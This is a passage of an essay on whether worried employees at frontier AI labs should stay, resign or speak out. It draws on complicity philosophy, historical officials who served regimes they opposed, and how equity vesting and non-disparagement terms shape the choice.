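Palisade Research tried to answer the suspicion directly with a project called frominside.ai. It filmed current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said that their fears were sincere and that their labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. The Jerusalem Post ran Reuters' report on the videos on 29 September, under the title *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the labs were racing "kind of blindfolded".

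Former employees in the project could be blunter about the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both, said that by pacing the frontier the labs meant "don't speed up a lot". Rosie Campbell said that before she left OpenAI in 2024, the company had become more divided into separate groups and its direction had become harder to influence. Nanda and Ceron Uribe described a danger and a race without accusing their own managers of anything specific. That may reflect what they believe, but a current employee has more to lose from a specific accusation than from a general one.

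Employees can describe the danger without saying what should be done about it. In 2025, Bagiński and Buteau argued that safety-minded lab employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. They wanted these employees to explain that a saner world would coordinate not to build such dangerous systems, at least until people understood how to build them safely.

Nanda rejected the proposal when employees and their critics debated it online. He thought a ban was politically infeasible, so calling for one would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence at work. He worried less about anyone being fired than about senior managers coming to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had already left Google and warned the public, and Nanda doubted that a few more employees would change many minds. He would have been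 surprised if even 50 had agreed to speak. To change a lab's culture, he recommended writing a persuasive internal memo.

His opponents thought he underestimated how closely politicians watch the labs. When an employee says that AI is risky, a politician can take her to mean that her company deserves more money, or that it should beat a less careful competitor. She is much harder to misunderstand if she asks the government to shut down every lab, including her own. One participant said that when politicians learn of the experts' fears, they ask whether the experts want to stop. If nobody at the labs says yes, the politicians may conclude that the danger is tolerable.

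The two sides also disagreed about communications rules. Nanda said a large company will usually let employees give interviews only if it trusts them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that its communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast. An employee who embarrasses the company will probably not get permission again, and one who gives interviews after being refused permission could be fired. An unapproved social media post is a smaller offence. Nanda considered these rules normal, and advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

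One opponent replied that a safety researcher is in an unusual position because her employer cites work like hers as a reason to let the race continue. He thought that if the company barred her from mentioning, even in passing, that she would prefer everyone to stop, she should resign and say publicly that this was why. This is a strong argument against accepting such a rule, but it would not apply to Nanda's choice if he sincerely thought a ban was the wrong thing to ask for. Nanda's statement in the 2026 video is consistent with his earlier position, since he gave a probability and did not call for a halt.

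One participant feared that if every worried employee were expected to call for a ban, peer pressure would lead people to make extreme statements. Outsiders could then no longer tell who believed what, and Nanda's refusal to say something he did not think useful would look like cowardice.

### Repeated resignations, and silence

Coxon's post came after Leike's and Sharma's and reached many times more people, so the view counts don't show a steady decline in public interest as more researchers resign. But three posts in very different circumstances cannot establish a trend.

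Later resignations will probably still be weaker evidence. Once people accept that lab researchers are sincerely afraid, another resignation only confirms what they already believe. Fame also raises *b*, the benefit to someone who is pretending, so the same sacrifice becomes less convincing. Later leavers may also be partly copying earlier ones, in which case ten resignations are not ten independent judgements. A resignation would still be informative if the person leaving disclosed something new, as Alex Turner did when he described his campaign against Google's Pentagon contract.

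Staying would also become stronger evidence of indifference if more of the researchers who fear extinction resigned. In the invented example, suppose that half of them resign in a given year, and 1% of the other researchers do. An outsider who sees a researcher stay should then lower the probability that she means what she says from 50% to about 34%. Nothing suggests that resignations at the labs are close to being this common.

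Silence is harder still to interpret, because an outsider can't infer employees' views from the fact that they work at a frontier lab. The lab employees who answered Bagiński and Buteau held very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated his view that racing to build superintelligence before anyone could make it safe seemed really bad. The Anthropic employee who thought his own capabilities work was probably good on balance also said, with about 70% confidence, that a worldwide halt lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. An OpenAI employee felt good about speeding up capabilities and opposed a pause, though he would have supported a ban on dangerous forms of superintelligence.

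Silence does not always mean that a company has threatened anyone. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being vaguely afraid to talk publicly, especially at OpenAI, though in hindsight he often could not identify anything concrete he should have feared. For a time he hardly cared whether he left OpenAI, but he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He later recommended looking for things to say that a company could not punish without being obviously unjust, so that even being fired would help make the point.

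## Complicity, and the official who stays to moderate

An employee may be convinced that resigning would neither slow her company down nor change anyone's mind, and still feel that she should not be doing the work. Philosophers disagree about whether this feeling is a good reason to leave or only a wish to stay morally pure. They have discussed the question mostly through weapons research and officials who opposed the governments they served. Two of the officials below worked for the Nazi state. Their cases test an argument under extreme conditions and do not imply that AI companies commit similar wrongs.

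### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", imagined a chemist called George who cannot find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George declines because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

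If George accepts, his family has an income and the weapons probably come more slowly. According to *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, utilitarians would tell him to take the job. They think the right act is the one with the best overall results, but Williams thought they were overlooking something.

*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of notes for a university ethics course, separates two objections in Williams's argument. One is that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what others do. If George refuses and the rival builds more weapons, a utilitarian counts those weapons against George. The other, which Williams stressed more, concerns integrity, by which he meant living by the commitments that make a person who he is. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of these, and a utilitarian asks him to set it aside whenever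 doing so would have better consequences overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

A critic can answer that George presumably hates chemical weapons because of what they do to people, so a choice that leads to more of these weapons is an odd way to honour his conviction. Integrity also cannot outweigh everything. In Williams's companion case, a man called Pedro will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will live. It is hard to believe that Jim's integrity is worth nineteen lives.

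But Jim knows what he will achieve, while George can only guess how zealous a stranger would be in the job. George also prevents harm only if he gets less weapons research done than his rival would. He would have to spend his career hoping that his own work went slowly, and probably hiding this from his colleagues. A capabilities researcher who stays because her successor would be keener is in much the same position, but a safety researcher is not, because she does good when her work succeeds.

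### What makes a contribution worse

Joe Carlsmith believed that a person could act rightly while working for a harmful company, but he offered no full theory of why. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin have developed one. It began when a young soldier in a country at war asked Lepora, after a medical talk, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

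Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that contributing to a wrong is "still wrong in itself" but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Their 2017 summary, *On complicity and compromise*, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are each fully responsible for it, so they are more than complicit. Someone who associates with a wrongdoer without affecting what he does is not complicit, however bad the association looks.

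The threshold for complicity is low. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* explains that a person is complicit if she contributes willingly and knows, or ought to know, both that she is contributing and that something is wrong with what she contributes to. She does not have to share the wrongdoer's aims.

How much blame she deserves is a matter of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short guide to the book, gives their formula, which in simpler letters is

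blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *P*)

- *R* is her responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and how much she knew.
- *B* is the badness of the main wrong.
- *C* is the size of her contribution.
- *P* is the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A contribution to a wrong is larger if it is central to the wrong, close to it in the chain of causes, hard to reverse, or essential, meaning that the wrong could not have happened without it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution. A second gunman who waits in case the first one misses makes only a potentially essential one, since the killing may succeed without him.

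Suppose, with invented numbers, that George and his rival both have an *R* of 1 and the weapons programme has a *B* of 10. If George takes the job, contributes 0.2 and wants the programme to fail, his blame is 2. If the rival takes it, contributes 0.3 and shares the programme's purpose to a degree of 4, his blame is 7. George would be much less to blame than his rival, but he would still have done something wrong. His blame would be zero only if someone had forced him, as a robber forces a bank teller to open a vault. Ordinary pressure at work is not enough, and the guide counts an engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal as complicit.

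Nobody can measure these quantities, but multiplying them implies that a small contribution to something catastrophic can be worse than a large contribution to something minor.

The formula measures blame for contributing to the wrong, but whether she should have contributed also depends on the good she achieved by doing so. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who mixed with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. The reviewer expected some readers to find this approach too consequentialist. Others may think that a threshold that includes so many people makes the word "complicity" useless. Lepora and Goodin set it low deliberately, so that people notice they have "a case to answer" before they are too committed to change course.

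On this view, Carlsmith's friends at companies he considers worse than Anthropic may be right to work there, but they still owe an explanation. Someone who denies any complicity has no reason to keep checking whether her explanation is still true.

### When one person's share makes no difference

Suppose a thousand engineers build a terrible weapon, and nine hundred could have built it just as quickly. Each engineer can truthfully say that the weapon would have been built just as quickly without her. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, nobody would be responsible for the weapon.

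The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejected this conclusion in his 2000 book *Complicity*. Under his Complicity Principle, as Luban (2021) summarises it in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, a person who intentionally takes part in a joint enterprise is accountable for the wrong it does, regardless of how much difference her own part makes. Lawson (2013) would widen the principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, even if she does not causally contribute to it.

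If Kutz is right, a capabilities researcher must answer for what her lab does even if someone else would have done her job, though that fact could be part of her answer. Kutz accepted that participants may deserve different responses, for example if some would prefer part of the shared project to fail. But he did not consider people who join a wrongful enterprise to moderate it, and his principle alone does not distinguish the engineer who designed the weapon from a clerk who ordered the paper. Lepora and Goodin's factors are more useful for judging how complicit someone is.

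### Arendt against the lesser evil

People who serve a government they oppose often say they are choosing the lesser evil. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who fled Germany in 1933, thought they were usually deceiving themselves. David Luban, who teaches law and philosophy at Georgetown University, examined her reasoning in detail.

Arendt held that in politics obedience is support, whatever a person privately thinks. She did not ask anyone to become a martyr. She argued that the regime would have collapsed if all the Germans who later said they had inwardly opposed Hitler had simply gone home in 1933. She rejected the defense that a successor would have been worse. That defense implied that the people who kept their posts had acted responsibly and that the refugees had deserted their country, and many Germans did accuse returning refugees of desertion.

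Arendt also thought that staying changes a person. "Those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil," she wrote. Colleagues look to one another to decide what is normal, so each person who carries on as usual reassures the rest. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, said his conscience was soothed when he saw that none of the senior officials around him objected to the plan to murder the Jews.

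Arendt's point about collapse depends on many people leaving together. An official deciding alone in 1933 could expect most colleagues to stay, which is the main reason Luban rejected Arendt's advice. Her claim about judgement is harder to dismiss, because it applies to each official separately.

### Two lawyers in Nazi Germany

Luban tested Arendt's view on two men who kept their jobs. Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on the persecution of the Jews. In 1935 he helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which reduced Jews to second-class status, and argued for applying them to as few people as possible. He later claimed to have spared up to 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent, and to have persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation. He also drafted a letter recommending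 the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He said this was a ploy to save them from death, and that he had first made sure the sterilisation was technically impossible. In December 1941 he learned of the mass murder of deported German Jews near Riga and asked for a transfer, but he stayed in his post for the fifteen months it took to arrange.

Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start. As a lawyer in military intelligence, he tried to make the army obey international law. In September 1941 he helped stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed. He failed to stop Hitler's 1942 order to shoot captured commandos. The next year he took some comfort from a ten-day delay in conscripting hundreds of thousands of people from occupied countries for forced labour. He also organised a secret circle that planned for a Germany after Hitler, and the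 regime executed him in 1945.

Luban thinks Lösener probably saved more lives than Moltke, but he distrusts Lösener's figures, which count names in registers. An exemption on paper did not guarantee anyone's safety, and Himmler may have had his own reasons for exempting mixed marriages. Lösener also said little about his other work during about ten years at a desk devoted to persecution, so his account leaves out most of the harm.

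Lösener was sure that a party zealot would have replaced him. But his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, partly sympathised with him, and thought Lösener was so preoccupied with the Nuremberg Laws that the two of them achieved less than they could have. Luban saw no reason to assume that Stuckart would have appointed a zealot. Even if Stuckart would have, Luban argued, Lösener was still the one who wrote the laws.

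Moltke and Lösener differ on Lepora and Goodin's factors. Both served willingly under a regime that was committing terrible wrongs. But Moltke shared none of its purposes, and Luban found that Moltke's legal work contributed nothing to its crimes. Lösener wanted to limit the persecution, but he held racist views and would have settled for a country in which Jews lived safely as inferiors.

Both men had some room to object. Lösener had allies inside the ministry but used only practical arguments, because he thought an appeal to humanity would fail at once. Moltke was more direct. In November 1939 he lost a vote on an economic warfare measure by 25 to 1, went to his chief for support, and won two days later. His famous military name and sympathetic commander protected him, but Luban thinks he also created room for himself by speaking up. Moltke noticed that when one person took a stand, a surprising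 number of others joined in.

Luban concluded that Arendt was wrong to rule out staying. Neither man's judgement collapsed as she had predicted, and both did good that they could not have done from home. But Luban defended only officials who keep resisting and who have allies, or at least silent sympathisers. He agreed with Arendt that an official without them should leave, because that official takes part in an evil without being able to reduce it.

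Luban's evidence supports only a modest conclusion, because he chose two remarkable men and said they were not representative. Officials who meant to resist but gradually stopped did not write memoirs about it. Much of the evidence about Lösener comes from Lösener, and a less generous reader could take the sterilisation letter as a sign that his judgement had slipped. *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a response to Luban, criticised him for concentrating on individuals instead of the structure they worked in. Lösener's definitions, for instance, spared some people but also made persecution look like orderly law, and Luban thought such laws prepared the public for something worse.

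Luban also reasoned that if officials could do good under Hitler, they can do good in less repressive regimes, though he acknowledged that this does not always follow. He knew an American government tax lawyer who was fired immediately after objecting that a Reagan administration plan was illegal, so a less repressive employer can still leave a dissenter less room than Moltke had.

Friedrich Reck, a Munich aristocrat who hated the Nazis, wrote in his diary after the failed attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944 that men like Moltke had for years provided cover for the regime's murders. Luban calls this unjust, since Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. But if even someone who hated the regime could mistake Moltke for a supporter, other Germans may have found his presence in the government reassuring.

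### Remaining effective over Vietnam

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) tried to explain how able and well-meaning people had taken the country so far into the Vietnam War. He recalled that some officials had doubts and that nobody had needed to silence them.

Their colleagues made them feel at home instead. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate. Each time the government considered escalating the war, his colleagues invited him to argue against it. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and the others felt good because they had listened. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he was rather pleased when his superior called him his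 "favorite dove".

Doubters also silenced themselves. A Washington official's greatest asset was his reputation for being effective, and he could lose it by objecting too often. He therefore gave way on one issue so that he would be heard on a later one. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap, and thought it kept people from speaking plainly inside the government and from resigning. An American official who resigned had no seat in parliament to return to, and he gave up whatever small chance he had of preventing something bad.

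The government also used its doubters to calm the public. These officials understood the critics, so their superiors sent them to meet protesting clergymen, academics and housewives and keep the protesters away from busy policy-makers. One humane colleague of Thomson's spent three-quarters of his working time on such tasks. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

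This is one participant's recollection, and Thomson conceded that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left before 1966. But Thomson's account shows a weakness in Luban's condition that an official should keep objecting. Ball kept objecting, and his objections became part of the government's routine for approving each escalation.

### The first Trump administration

American officials argued over the same choice after 2016. Luban compares only the structure of the decision, and insists there is no moral equivalence between today's populist leaders and Hitler.

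He makes the case for staying by imagining a government lawyer who dislikes a new leader's programme. Most of her colleagues are decent and conscientious. If she leaves, an ignorant radical will probably replace her. If she opposes the leader openly, her superiors will stop inviting her to meetings, so she plays along and tries to soften what she can. After a while she finds it hard to tell whether she is softening the programme or it is changing her.

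James Comey, the former FBI director, thought the change was predictable. He wrote in 2019 that an official who wants to stay has to be seen as on the president's team, and so makes further compromises and adopts the president's language, until "He has eaten your soul." Chuck Park resigned from the foreign service the same year, saying he could no longer justify belonging to a "complacent state".

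Erica Newland spent the first two years of the administration as a career lawyer at the Justice Department. She knew of Lösener, and later said that if she had stayed, she would have become the kind of official who sought exemptions for people of partly Jewish ancestry and felt this was better than nothing. In her reply to Luban, *A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), Newland wrote that he had captured the challenges she and her colleagues faced.

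Most of this testimony comes from critics of the administration, and a lawyer who quietly talked a superior out of something may not be free to say so. Voters had also chosen this government. An official could argue against a policy or refuse an illegal order, but secretly obstructing a lawful one meant putting her own judgement above the voters'.

### Four questions for an insider

An employee who says she is staying at a frontier lab to moderate it can test the claim with four questions drawn from these cases:

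- What has she in fact prevented?
- Who would do her job if she left?
- Does her presence make the company look more responsible than it is?
- Can she still say no?

Moltke could have answered the first question with specific orders and dates, and an employee who relies on her influence should be able to give similar specifics. Thomson's experience is a warning to an employee who is saving her objections for a greater danger. Hirschman hoped that enlightened officials who kept quiet would act when the crisis came, but someone who has given in for years may have lost the habit of objecting.

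The answer to the second question may be that her successor would be nearly as good, as Lösener's might have been. Even if the successor would be much worse, a capabilities researcher has only George's defence, and Kutz would still hold her accountable for her part.

Remmelt Ellen's complaint about safety-washing is a form of the third question. Evan Hubinger was free to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. This may show that the company tolerates unwelcome truths, or that it permits warnings without acting on them, as Johnson's government did with Ball. But lab employees can correct a misleading impression much more safely than Moltke could. Carlsmith tried to do so by explaining the limits of his endorsement of Anthropic.

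While at OpenAI, Leo Gao could answer the fourth question by pointing to work he had declined. An employee who has never declined any work doesn't know whether she is still able to refuse.

Two differences limit the comparison. A lab is a private company and cannot compel anyone to work for it, so Arendt's remark about what would happen if everyone went home applies better to a lab than to a state with police and prisons. An employee also owes her company less than an official may owe the public.

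The harm is also uncertain, since a catastrophe from AI may never happen, whereas the Nuremberg Laws were certain to hurt people. Some employees believe their lab makes a catastrophe less likely, and if they are right, the lab may be doing nothing wrong for them to be complicit in. An employee who disagrees can hold that the lab is already doing wrong by imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

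The labs' leaders do not want a catastrophe either, and many of them are sincerely trying to prevent one. An employee who shares their hopes does not share a wicked purpose, though she may be helping to pursue victory in a race she considers reckless. In this respect the labs are closer to Thomson's Washington, where decent people did great harm, than to Lösener's ministry. Good intentions can also make it harder to leave, because it is unpleasant to accuse considerate colleagues of something terrible.

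Finally, a lab employee can usually leave without much hardship. Luban says Lösener could have resigned without facing persecution but would have been out of work. George's children were suffering. A researcher whom other employers want to hire has neither excuse, so on Lepora and Goodin's account she bears more responsibility for what she contributes by staying.

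## How pay, shares and colleagues affect the decision

A researcher whom other employers want to hire can leave a frontier lab without much hardship, but she may still give up millions of dollars in shares. Pay can also affect her judgement before she thinks of leaving. Because she profits from the lab's success, she may find it easier to believe that its work is safe, and so may never consider resigning.

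An employee who resigns normally loses her unvested shares and keeps the vested ones. Vested shares therefore give her no financial reason to stay, but she has a stake in the company's success until she sells them. A high cash salary makes leaving expensive, but it depends much less on the share price.

### What an employee forfeits

Technology start-ups pay staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. These usually vest over four years. Traditionally, nothing vests during the first year, known as the cliff, and then a quarter of the total vests at once. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the cliff as a tool that start-ups have used for decades to keep staff.

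OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new employees must wait for their first shares to vest, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which added that Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Carta emphasised the competition for researchers, and thought OpenAI would rather let someone leave early with a lot of money than fail to recruit her. The change also protects a recruit who objects to a project in her first few months. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in September 2026, which is why Jacob Coxon left with no shares, as Axios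 reported.

In this invented example, a company grants a researcher shares worth $4.8 million, which vest evenly over 48 months, and the share price stays the same. If there is an initial waiting period, she receives the shares accumulated during it when it ends. The table shows how much she forfeits by resigning, in millions of dollars.

| Resigns after | No wait | Six-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
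|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 36 months | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 48 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These sums overstate the price of leaving, because most of the shares a researcher forfeits are pay for future work, and another employer would pay her for that time. The amount she gains by staying a little longer is a better measure. If she must wait twelve months to receive any shares, she loses nearly $1.2 million that she has already worked for if she resigns the day before her first anniversary. After the anniversary, she earns another $100,000 in shares for each month she stays.

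If a company's shares become ten times as valuable after it grants them, an employee whose grant was worth $100,000 a month will receive $1 million a month, which few other employers will match. Early employees of fast-growing labs therefore give up the most by leaving, although they may already own enough vested shares that they don't need a job. Companies also tend to grant more shares to people they want to keep, so these employees may always have unvested shares to lose by leaving.

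*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found evidence that the prospect of forfeiting unvested equity keeps people in their jobs. The study examined American companies that let executives' options vest early, before a new accounting rule made companies count options as an expense. The companies mainly wanted to avoid reporting that expense, so their decisions had little to do with whether an executive wanted to leave. More chief executives resigned once they could do so without losing their options. They presumably left for ordinary career reasons, and a frightened researcher might care less about money. But the study isolates the effect of forfeiture much better than a comparison between well-paid and badly paid staff would.

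### Turning shares into money

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. They usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff at a set price and decides who may sell and how much. According to one Anthropic employee, many colleagues who sold shares in earlier offers used the proceeds to exercise more of their options, because for tax reasons this could greatly increase the amount they later gave to charity. Exercising more options also made their plans depend more on Anthropic's success.

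Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Its roughly 5,300 employees together reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though recent recruits probably have far less than early employees.

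Anthropic employees could not sell most of their shares at once. The company's lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, ends in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The early stages cover both former and current employees, so someone with vested shares gains no obvious advantage by staying until the restrictions end. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale, and many must do so 60 days before. Canelakes cites an AP report that many employees will be unable to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

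The listing should eventually make it easier to leave, because an employee who has sold enough shares can live without a salary and no longer depends on one company's fortunes. Until then, a public warning that lowers the share price costs her and most of her colleagues money. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) and Canelakes report that the shares had already fallen from $97.17 at the close of their first day to below $83 by the following Tuesday. The selling rules may help employees who want to argue from inside. Mint reports that the rules let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, since nobody can rush to trade on it.

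Tangermann also reported that Anthropic's seven founders had filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares. Their pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that they owned about $140 billion and were selling about 1.4% of it. The people with the most power over the company's decisions still have nearly all of their financial stake in its success.

### Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement terms

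Former employees who criticised OpenAI could lose their vested shares under its departure agreement, which destroyed William Saunders's remaining trust in the company. According to Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the agreement and was quoted in Futurism, the ban on criticism lasted for life and barred former employees from even acknowledging that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could also lose their shares.

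Few employees would have expected this, because when they joined they had agreed to sign a "general release" if they left, which usually means only that the two sides give up legal claims against each other. They reportedly had sixty days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales that let them turn their holdings into cash, so even those who signed had reason not to annoy the company.

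Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets. Some people who read about his refusal wanted to raise money to replace part of what he had lost, partly to encourage others to refuse too.

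After Vox published the terms in May, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not take them from people who refused to sign, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said he had been unaware of the provision. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo would therefore keep his shares, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

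OpenAI never carried out the threat, but a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced. Piper had noticed that no former OpenAI employees were talking after several prominent resignations. Her reporting and Kokotajlo's refusal together gave OpenAI a reason to change its policy, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Anyone considering a job at a lab could ask to see the departure agreement before accepting.

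### The dispute over Carlsmith's shares

After Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking shares. The critic thought that anyone who evaluates Claude's character should first make sure they would not lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. The critic added that people who influence a lab's risk assessments would ideally sell their other AI investments too, but considered this less urgent because employees affect their own company's value much more than that of other companies.

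Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Shares can lead someone to underestimate a danger, and they can tempt even someone who estimates it correctly to put their interests as a shareholder ahead of the world's. He thought the problem was worst among a company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He still planned to accept his own shares for now, if he stayed long enough for them to vest, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

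His reasons were partly altruistic, since he could give a lot of the money away. But he said he also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. One difficulty with his plan is that he will have a great deal of money at stake if he reconsiders.

Another Anthropic employee said his shares hardly affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for something commercially costly, he did not notice himself thinking about them. He believed other things distorted his judgement far more, such as the people around him, his secure and prestigious job, his fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and the appeal of being in the know. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

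Others in the discussion wondered why anyone would care more about money than about human survival. The critic answered that employees will rarely face such a stark choice. The risk is so hard to measure that it will seldom be obvious that survival is at stake or that stopping would help. Even honourable people can then talk themselves into the convenient conclusion.

Anthropic accepts this reasoning for its trustees, the outside experts who can choose most of its directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, says they are meant to be "financially disinterested". This rule is easier to apply to trustees than to staff, because trustees don't depend on the company for their careers. But the argument for it seems just as strong for an employee who decides whether a model is safe to release.

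### Experiments on biased judgement

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments that support the critic. Pairs of participants read the same evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. They also guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. Those representing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those representing the driver.

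When participants learned their side before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. This suggests that having a side changed how they interpreted the evidence, and that they weren't just pretending to believe what suited them. Carlsmith counted himself lucky to have formed and published many of his views on AI before he joined a lab. The experiment suggests that forming views beforehand offers some protection against this bias, but not when he interprets new evidence about Anthropic's own models.

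Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias, but warning them about it did not, because they expected it to affect only their opponents. The experiments show that an honest person can be biased without noticing, so the Anthropic employee's account of his own motives is weak evidence. The experiments involved strangers, small sums and a single session, so they cannot show how strongly millions of dollars affect a researcher over several years.

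Carlsmith disclosed his conflict of interest, which is better than hiding it, but disclosure has limits. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20. When the second group had to disclose their interest, they suggested about $24, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the guessers to discount what they said.

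The advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so the result may not apply to a philosopher who publishes long arguments that readers can check. But the result is still a reason not to treat disclosing a conflict of interest as a substitute for removing it.

An employee who owns shares also risks losing money when she warns of danger, which is evidence that she is sincere, though participants in the discussion about Carlsmith doubted that this would persuade a suspicious public. It might work better among colleagues, because an employee who argues for a costly delay can point out that it will reduce the value of her own shares as well as theirs.

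### Friends, housing and visas

The Anthropic employee may still be right that people influence him more than money does. Shaya Zarkesh came to a similar view of his own reasoning after he left. If most of an employee's friends work at her lab, resigning over its conduct can seem like an accusation against them. If she also lives with colleagues, she hears the same opinions at home as at work, and she may want to move out after resigning.

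An employee may find it harder to give up beliefs she shares with her colleagues than to leave her job. If they all think their company is the responsible one, they can answer each doubt with an argument everyone already accepts, and if she keeps raising it, she may start to feel she is being difficult. But colleagues may also agree because they have seen the same evidence, or because the company hired people who already thought alike, so their agreement doesn't prove bias.

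Immigration rules can make leaving much riskier for some employees than for others. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer who will sponsor her, obtain a different immigration status or leave the country. She can reduce this risk by arranging a new job before she resigns, but she has less control if she is dismissed after a dispute. She therefore takes a larger risk than her American colleagues when she refuses work or argues with a manager. Starting her own non-profit may also be impractical.

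One participant in the discussion accepted that friends and colleagues probably influence people more than shares do, but did not think this was a reason to take the shares. The participant argued that people should avoid the financial conflict of interest and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the social one.

### Possible remedies

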